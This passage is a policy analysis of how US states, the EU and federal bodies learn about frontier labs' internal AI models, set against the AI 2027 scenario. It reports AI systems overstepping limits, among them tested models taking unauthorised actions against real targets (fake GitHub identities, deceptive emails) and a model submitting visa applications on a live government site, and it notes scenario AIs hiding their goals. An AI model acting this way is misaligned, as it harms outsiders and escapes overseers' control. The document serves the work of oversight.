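Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to name their main owners, offices and contacts, but not their models. The state publishes a list of the registered companies. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day. The maximum penalty for breaking the act's main reporting rules is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

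The RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. An internal model is therefore more likely than a public one to fall outside the law. For example, the act plainly covers a chatbot sold across the country but might not cover a model that staff in San Francisco run on servers in Texas. Kwon and Casper also note that the act has no equivalent of California's protections for employees.

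Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that large developers must send regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They must report critical safety incidents to that agency and the state attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law protects employees who raise safety concerns and sets up confidential channels for them.

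Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these compliance audits and says no other US law requires them. An auditor could catch a lab that had ignored its own safety framework. But a lab can comply while its internal models improve rapidly, so Illinois couldn't learn from a clean audit how fast AI was progressing.

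### The European Union

European law may cover some internal models, though nobody has tested this. Kwon and Casper start from the AI Act's definition of putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. The act's duties for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. But Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the act, treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Labs normally connect an internal model to tools and company data, so Kwon and Casper think most internal models in real use would count as being on the market.

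The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, provided they don't affect people's rights. But under the recital, models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Recitals guide courts but don't bind them, so a lab could still contest this reading.

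The act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a lab can't use this exemption for AI that speeds up the development of its own commercial models. A lab that keeps its staff and servers in California has a better defence, because it can say it hasn't put the model into service in Europe.

If the rules do apply, the company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. European officials would then learn about the model much sooner than they could from a quarterly summary.

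The Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the act, also contains the most relevant reporting requirement about AI research. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But according to Kwon and Casper, that detailed report is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

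The Code's incident rules apply throughout a model's life and cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving models that a company never releases. Signatories have two to 15 days to report an incident to the Commission's AI Office, depending on the kind of harm. If the European rules applied to Agent-2, OpenBrain might have to report the model's theft to the AI Office but not to California authorities.

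European fines are far larger than state fines, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million. EU whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the act. The Commission must keep companies' secrets and has no duty to tell the US government what it learns.

### What the lab would owe for a model like Agent-3

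Suppose a lab in San Francisco finishes a model like Agent-3 on 1 December 2026 and uses it only for its own research. The lab is large enough for all three state laws to apply, and staff in its New York office use the model too. It sent its last quarterly summary to California on 30 November. Nobody in the EU uses the model, and there are no incidents.

| Date | What is due | Recipient | What the recipient learns |
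|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| From 1 January 2027 | Registration | New York's financial regulator | The lab's owners and contacts |
| By 28 February | Internal-use summary | California Office of Emergency Services | The lab's conclusions about catastrophic risk |
| By about 31 March | Internal-use summary | New York's financial regulator | The same |
| During 2027 | Regular internal-use summaries | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The same |
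| From 2028 | Annual audit | An independent auditor | Whether the lab complied |

The New York date is based on the assumption that the first three months start on the day the law takes effect. None of the entries requires the lab to report how much the model speeds up research.

If the progress multiplier is 4, the lab makes 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress by the end of February. If the lab told California it would report every six months and the state accepted this as reasonable, the lab could make 24 months of progress before the first summary arrived. By then it might have replaced the model with a better one.

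Neither the president nor Congress would receive any of these reports automatically. New York officials could forward a summary in the spring of 2027 if they thought it important, and a covered employee in California could go to a federal authority at any time. Otherwise, the law lets the lab decide whether to tell the federal government.

A quarterly schedule also becomes less useful as AI progress speeds up. With the multipliers from *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes 10 months of ordinary progress in the first quarter of 2027, 18 in the second and 85 in the third. The autumn summary would therefore have to cover about seven years' worth of research.

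*AI 2027* came out before any of these state laws had passed, and under them more people would know about OpenBrain's work than the scenario lists. Officials in California might read about the risks of Agent-2 by the end of March, before Congress first learns of OpenBrain's progress from a product release in July. State officials could do little about the risks, though, because the California and New York acts let the state sue over missing or false reports but don't give officials the power to stop a lab from using a model.

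### Can California check what the labs report?

About a year after the California act passed, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assessed it fairly favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that governments could lock in bad rules by acting too early, or expose people to serious harm by waiting. California's answer is to have companies manage their own risks and disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

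The study also shows that California officials still have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how to sort through incident information. Ziosi and colleagues recommend stronger testing, better information about serious incidents and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since taken related jobs, including one writer at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and an adviser at OpenAI.

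They say California's approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either the California or the New York law. The text of the California act supports Kwon and Casper. The Office must review incident reports and the attorney general can sue over false statements, but the act gives neither an express right to inspect a model or see the data behind a summary.

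Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two new California laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. These laws could give the state a source of evidence other than the labs, if it requires labs to let the assessors examine their internal models.

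### Proposals to close the gap

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, had not become law by the end of summer 2026. It would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights, much as Congress does in the three-company scenario. Congress would get annual updates on the programme.

Kwon and Casper point out that under this bill the department could demand information from any covered developer, but would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying has no effect on a model that never leaves the company. They think a lab could ignore its duties for years undetected unless an employee came forward or the lab released the model. The objection is weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, since officials already know to ask them.

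A new federal reporting law could also reduce what some state officials know. California can let labs follow equivalent federal rules on incidents instead of its own, even if the reports no longer go to the state. New York can do the same, but labs would have to send it copies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes simply copying California's act nationwide, on the grounds that transparency alone is not enough. The best reply is that Congress might lock in the wrong safety rules if it acts without better evidence, a dilemma that Ziosi and colleagues describe. But a national version of California's confidential summaries would produce little evidence about AI research, because nobody would have to report how much of that research AI was doing.

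OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the act to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, in case one breaches another organisation's security and compromises its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that circumvent a lab's own security. Monitoring might have shortened the delay in detecting the attack on Hugging Face, but officials would not learn from it about a model that behaves well and triples the speed of research.

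California's experts published much broader recommendations on 18 November 2026. Random Length News reports that the experts want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They also propose wider incident reporting, emergency powers to shut down dangerous models, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Lawmakers would still have to enact these proposals.

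Testing during training would be the most useful of these measures for government awareness, because outsiders could learn about a model before the lab finished it. The cap would be harder to enforce. By Anthropic's count, AI was already completing about a quarter of the company's R&D work in August 2026, but people were still supervising it. If the law adopted the phrase "without human input", a lab could automate nearly all of its research and stay under the cap by having a person approve the final design. Any such law would also apply in only one state, and federal law could override it.

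Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs could use the existing summaries to report the details of internal use described in the first section, such as how much of the computing they use to run models goes to internal ones. This change might not need a new statute, and it would give officials evidence about research automation as well as catastrophic risk.

Labs have reasons to object. Figures on computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors, and news that one lab had shifted much of its computing to internal research might push others to do the same. Tests of AI research ability are expensive to run reliably, and the best models may soon score too highly for the results to be informative. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs address the first two problems by publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders who sign confidentiality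 agreements. That seems workable, but it would again leave the best information with very few people.

They would have labs report benchmark scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The lab in the example would then owe a report in December, soon after it finished the model, instead of at the end of February.

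## What labs show governments without a statute

A lab doesn't have to report a new model to the federal government if it keeps the model for its own use, so most of what federal officials learn about such a model depends on arrangements the lab has agreed to. These arrangements multiplied in 2026. Five companies had signed testing agreements by May, the White House produced a review framework in August, and six companies promised President Trump in September that they would hire auditors. Nearly all of these arrangements take effect when a lab plans a release or a visible accident occurs, and a model that does research inside a lab may involve neither.

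### How the tests work

CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies that build them. It announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes the work as pre-deployment evaluations and other research.

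Companies can give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The agreements cover testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

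Officials have therefore seen models that the public has not, but an unreleased model may be one the company plans to release next month. The agreements centre on testing before release, and a model that a company never plans to sell has no release to prompt a test. The company can still share such a model voluntarily, as FrontierAI does in the Diplomacy scenario when it gives CAISI its latest internal model around New Year 2027. The real agreements seem to allow this without requiring it. They may also allow OpenBrain's narrow reading of "deployment" in *AI 2027*.

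UK AISI depends on the labs' consent too. Britain set it up in 2023, and leading labs have voluntarily let it test models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Voluntary tests can still produce findings that embarrass a lab. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards against hacking. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

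In most of the scenarios, officials learn about a model's capabilities before its problems. In this case, a government body itself found the problem. This weakens the scenarios' assumption for models that a lab agrees to hand over, but not for those it keeps.

### Who hears the results

CAISI's findings can reach some other agencies in the executive branch. It runs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, brings together experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* lists information-sharing as one purpose of the agreements.

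The taskforce's membership looks a lot like the list of 50 officials in OpenBrain's silo in *AI 2027*. The taskforce is older than the scenario, so Kokotajlo and colleagues may have had it in mind. Neither group includes anyone from Congress.

In 2026 the results became harder for anyone outside the executive to see. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

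Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer relationship with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Reporting to the White House lets the president learn of findings sooner, but everyone else learns of them later if the centre publishes nothing. *AI 2027* likewise assumes that the president is told and Congress isn't.

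### The objection to wider access to Mythos

The Trump administration became interested in unreleased models rather suddenly. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Claude Mythos Preview with changing officials' minds. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. About four weeks after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models, an idea its officials had mocked when President Biden pursued it.

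The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120. It said that a model this good at hacking might get into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and the extra customers. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. Meanwhile, the NSA was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

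Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its relationship with the government, which was already trying to designate it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

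The episode is good evidence for part of Aschenbrenner's account. General warnings had failed to change official opinion for more than a year, and then a demonstration of hacking, one of the two kinds of alarming demonstration he had named, changed it within weeks. The episode also supports the detail in *AI 2027* that officials who learn of a powerful model worry about its use as a weapon and pay less attention to what it does for AI research.

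However, the objection concerned only who outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff could keep using it, and the White House knew enough to object only because the company had announced the model. A policy that did no more than keep strong models from customers would increase the number of models that only a lab's own staff use.

According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee that spring. That is more than OpenBrain tells Congress in *AI 2027*, but it came after the public announcement of Mythos Preview and concerned the cyber threats the labs' new models posed.

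### Thirty days before release

The White House then tried to turn its improvised objection into a procedure. The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a planned executive order. Under the order, labs would voluntarily share their models with the government up to 90 days before public release, and intelligence agencies would help review them. In June, Trump ordered officials to create a framework, which they presented to the leading companies in August with a reported window of 30 days.

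The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The June order lets the government classify the tests it uses to identify these models, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

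Such a framework would help very little with the models in *AI 2027*. Agent-3 starts work in March 2027, and OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini at the start of July. With a 90-day window, officials could receive Agent-3-mini at the beginning of April, if it existed by then. Agent-3 would already have been running for a month, which at a progress multiplier of 4 would put officials four months of ordinary algorithmic progress behind. With a 30-day window, they would receive Agent-3-mini at the beginning of June and be 12 months behind. In both cases they would be testing the weaker model. OpenBrain never sells Agent-3 itself, so there would be no release date to count back from.

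One reported provision does affect internal use. During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit employees' access. Nolan reads this as restricting a lab's use of its own model while the government evaluates it, and notes that earlier proposals had largely overlooked internal deployment. But the restriction would apply only to models that a lab chose to submit, and it gives the lab a reason not to submit them. That reason would become much stronger as the models became more useful for research. If OpenBrain had to use Agent-2 instead of Agent-3 for a month, it would make three months of ordinary progress in that time instead of four. If it had to fall back from Agent-4 to its August systems, it would make 25 months of progress instead of 50.

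People who disagree about AI regulation have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what it says. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, considered the framework a licensing system in all but name and feared it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could see and question it. Her objection is the most relevant to government awareness, because a secret framework run partly by intelligence agencies could keep some officials well informed while Congress didn't know which models they had examined.

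Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the government intervened more forcefully earlier in 2026, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, it also affected internal use. But officials learn nothing new about a model by banning access to it, and they can't ban access to a model they don't know exists.

### London waits its turn

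In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. He added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

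Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

The outcome resembles the one in *AI 2027*, where the British government is also left uninformed, but the cause is different. In the scenario, the British don't know that the company's best models exist because of how the company interprets its own promise. In September 2026, the cause was a request from the White House. British officials knew that Mythos 5.1 existed because Anthropic had announced it, but they had no chance to test it. The request still allowed them to test new models later. If an American review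 took the full 30 days and the British one began afterwards, UK AISI would wait about a month, which is equivalent to four months of ordinary progress at Agent-3's multiplier.

The allies' access to obsolete copies of Agent-3 later in the same story and the secrecy of American officials in the Arms race scenario are closer parallels. Both rest on the assumption that an ally's knowledge depends on what Washington permits, and the request supports that assumption. It also weakens the idea that a well-drafted promise from a lab would be enough to keep London informed, because the lab may break it if its own government asks.

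### Auditors who answer to the board

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The text adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation.

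The administration prefers voluntary steps because it wants to stay ahead of China and thinks strict rules would slow American companies. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings alarmist and argued that people at the labs have to accept responsibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the White House that AI has very real risks and that how to address them was still under discussion.

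The accord had no public timetable for several weeks. On 3 December officials met the signatories, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring the alignment of their models. The monitoring is meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

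This is the only one of the White House's measures that could routinely cover a model a lab never offers for release. A model can break into someone's systems during training or testing, so controls against that would have to apply inside the company. But the auditor's reports go to the company's board. Officials might learn that a company has controls and whether an auditor thinks they work, but not what the internal model can do or how much research it does.

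In Kastner's scenario, an auditor of this kind might expose the chief executive's secret training if it arrived before the AIs could hide their goals. But the company would choose and pay the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes him and reports that Governor Newsom's expert panel proposed that state officials, rather than the companies, consider choosing each company's auditor.

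Amodei had already committed Anthropic to a more intrusive arrangement in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would assess its work from within. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company appears to have announced by early December that its evaluators had started work, and hiring an auditor under the accord would not by itself fulfil the pledge.

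In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, outside researchers help to expose Agent-4. Embedded evaluators could do the same with a real internal model. This would help officials only if the evaluators were free to tell them what they found and the lab let the evaluators examine its newest model, not just the one it was about to sell.

### "Not optional"

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will review how agencies hear about AI-related breaches and failures and recommend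 improvements, including ones the government can make under its existing powers.

The Super Intelligence Force's first case arrived within days. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website during testing. The Force responded that notifying the government and repairing the harm was "not optional" and a critical national security duty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In a statement quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it also warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

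The Force named no law that created this duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of the announcement specified neither a way of checking compliance nor a penalty. When the Force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, it did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account. The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published practices for handling incidents during training, which Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes as voluntary. A day later Clayton used the visa case in an interview to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). This suggests that the October statement had not already created a legal duty.

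The Force has some indirect power. Clayton argued in September that consumer-protection and product-liability law, enforced by the Justice Department and other agencies, can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Ferguson's FTC can investigate companies. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) finds the task force's practical effect still unclear, and much of its founding memorandum concerns misuse by foreign states and criminals.

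Governments mostly use these powers after something has gone wrong. An investigator could demand records about an internal model but would first need a reason to investigate, and would not have one if the model tripled the speed of research without harming anyone.

By November the Force had moved from warnings to incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the Force met on 12 November to discuss how banks, energy suppliers and other critical industries could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg's account of what seems to be the same meeting, reports that officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber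 incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them too. Officials worried that fear of regulatory action was keeping companies from sharing important information.

The inequality in the section on *AI 2027* helps explain the change. October's warning was an attempt to raise *D*, the damage to a lab if the government finds out what it hid. November's offer of limited liability lowers *C*, the loss a lab expects from disclosing. The chance of discovery, *p*, is already fairly high for an attack on somebody else's website, because the victim or an independent researcher may notice. Some labs admitted to incidents only after researchers had discovered them. A large penalty would have less effect on disclosure of an internal model that behaves well, because *p* stays low.

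The Force has given little sign of asking for this kind of information. Michael's system is to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the Force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton did say he wanted candid dialogue with companies, so that the government is informed at each step without holding anyone back. That dialogue could include progress in automating research, if a lab chose to bring it up. The Force's own recommendations are due about 12 February 2027, 120 days after the adoption of its charter.

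### What reaches a model that never ships

| Arrangement | Does it reach a model never offered for release? | Who learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI testing | Only if the lab volunteers it | The testers; for CAISI, other federal agencies too |
| Objection to wider Mythos access | No | Nobody new |
| Ban on release to foreign nationals | Not as reported | Nobody new |
| August framework | Only if the lab submits it | Selected officials, including at the NSA |
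| US-first request | Only if the lab was going to share it | American testers before British ones |
| White House accord | Yes, through internal controls | The auditor and the company's board |
| Super Intelligence Force | After an incident | Federal officials the lab notifies |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly; terms unclear | The evaluators |

Together, the arrangements support the assumption that the executive branch will be better informed than Congress or America's allies. They give less support to the idea that the president will learn of an internal model within two months, as happens with Agent-3. Real labs share some of OpenBrain's motives for briefing the White House, but the procedures they agreed to in 2026 do not require them to do so.

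They also make any scenario in which the government is oblivious less plausible. By December 2026 officials had tested unreleased models, delayed access to others and put the director of national intelligence in charge of the subject. A lab that kept its best model secret would be hiding it from people who meet its representatives regularly and know what to ask. But regular contact would not rule out a plot like the one in Kastner's scenario.

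Two proposals from the autumn would have labs provide the missing information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make labs disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Newsom's panel recommended that developers reveal how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Either proposal would give officials evidence about a model like Agent-3 while the lab was still using it internally.

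Congress may also try to get its own information. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the members elected in November might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress by a veto-proof majority, though he calls the signs unclear. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he also considers it entirely possible that China is stealing American model weights, which would in a sense give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. If he is right, China is ahead of most of Washington in access, as it is in *AI 2027*.

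## Whether officials can understand what they are told

If a lab told the US government in January 2027 that an internal model had tripled the speed of the lab's research, somebody would have to receive the report, check it, explain it to people with authority and get them to act. Different offices handle these jobs. CAISI has experience testing models but has little money and no legal power over the labs. The people who can restrict a model are mostly cabinet secretaries and White House staff with many other responsibilities.

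*AI 2027* counts the officials who know about Agent-2 but gives little idea of whether they could judge what OpenBrain told them.

### Fifty officials and the real agencies

CAISI would be a natural place to send the report. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and it also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, therefore puts its budget at about $15 million. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing. If CAISI spent its money in these proportions, each employee would cost

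$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

and $15 million would pay for about 33 people. On the $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported in November, it could afford about 22. The whole centre may therefore be smaller than the group of 50 officials in OpenBrain's silo. *AI 2027* puts only five people from the institute in the silo, which is believable for an organisation of this size, but in reality those five would also have other labs' models and Chinese models to test.

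| Body | Officials in OpenBrain's silo | Resources in 2026 | Role in judging models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 15 | Science office: about $8 million and 33 posts | Hears findings and sets policy |
| Defense Department | 10 | NSA budget is secret | NSA helps run classified cyber tests |
| CISA | 10 | Nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025 | Helps run classified cyber tests |
| CAISI | 5 | $10–15 million; perhaps 22 to 33 people | Tests models that labs volunteer |
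| UK AISI | 0 | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Tests models that labs volunteer |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 0 | At least one specialist in frontier AI policy | Receives risk summaries and incident reports |

The silo's other 10 officials come from the Energy Department, whose knowledge of weapons CAISI would probably need for some of its tests.

The White House figures come from the House Science Committee (2026) and cover the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on all of science. If the 15 White House officials in *AI 2027* all worked there, they would make up almost half of its staff. Many would more likely be national security staff who know more about China than about machine learning.

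CISA looks least like its fictional counterpart. In *AI 2027*, ten of its officials know about a secret model within weeks. According to IFP, the real agency still had no access to Claude Mythos in 2026, weeks after the model's release, although its job is to defend critical infrastructure against the kind of attack Mythos could carry out. MeriTalk reported in April that the administration wanted to cut another $707 million from the agency's budget.

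Britain has a much larger testing team than the US. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British government's total backing at £360 million. AI Directory repeats UK AISI's own figure of over 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. *AI 2027* therefore leaves out the government testers who may be best able to judge OpenBrain's claims. The White House has asked to test models before London does, which has a similar effect because the larger team has to wait.

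Secrecy also limits who can use a test result. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the June executive order has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the classified tests of AI's hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. California officials who wanted to compare a lab's summary with these results would need security clearances and a federal agency willing to share them.

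A warning can also fail to reach officials because the person who has it doesn't know whom to tell. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical lab where a few employees think a new research model threatens national security but don't know whom to contact or how to get an official to take them seriously. The paper recommends a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and regular government interviews with lab employees. An interviewer who asked the same questions every month would also notice when the answers changed.

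### Signs that research is speeding up

A claim that research has tripled in speed is hard to judge without the figures behind it. Chan and colleagues propose that labs report a standard set of indicators to governments and independent auditors. They draw on *Measuring AI R&D automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and four co-authors, for the signs of weakening human oversight. Four indicators matter most for judging the pace of research, and each can mislead.

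| Indicator | What acceleration would look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | AI moves from writing code to choosing and running experiments | The lab counts many easy tasks |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The lab needs less computing power for the same ability, and the savings come faster than usual | One lucky discovery, or a test that flatters it |
| Computing power for internal use | More chips run AI researchers and their experiments | Weak sales, or one large training run |
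| Gap between internal and released models | The internal model pulls further ahead | The lab postpones a release for safety or business reasons |

Efficiency is the easiest of these to convert into a progress multiplier. Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If a lab's algorithms become *g* times as efficient over *t* years, then on that assumption

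*m* = ln *g* / (*t* × ln 3)

A lab that triples its efficiency in three months has a multiplier of 4 if efficiency normally triples in a year. An official who received monthly figures would see efficiency rise by about 44% a month, compared with a normal 10%. But the multiplier depends on the assumed normal rate. The same three months imply a multiplier of 6.3 if efficiency normally doubles each year, and 3.2 if it normally quadruples.

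None of these figures shows whether the speed-up will last. To judge that, officials need an estimate of *r*, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues explain that estimating *r* requires data on how labs divide their research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. The value of *r* also greatly affects how often officials need reports. Under the central estimates, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, and a quarterly report would then cover two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace.

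Officials also need to know who is supervising the work, because efficiency figures might look the same whether a lab tripled its research speed under close supervision or by letting people stop checking the work. Chan and colleagues want labs to report how they decide to give AI a larger role in research, where AI influences high-stakes decisions, and what has gone wrong with internal systems.

### Several numbers for one lab

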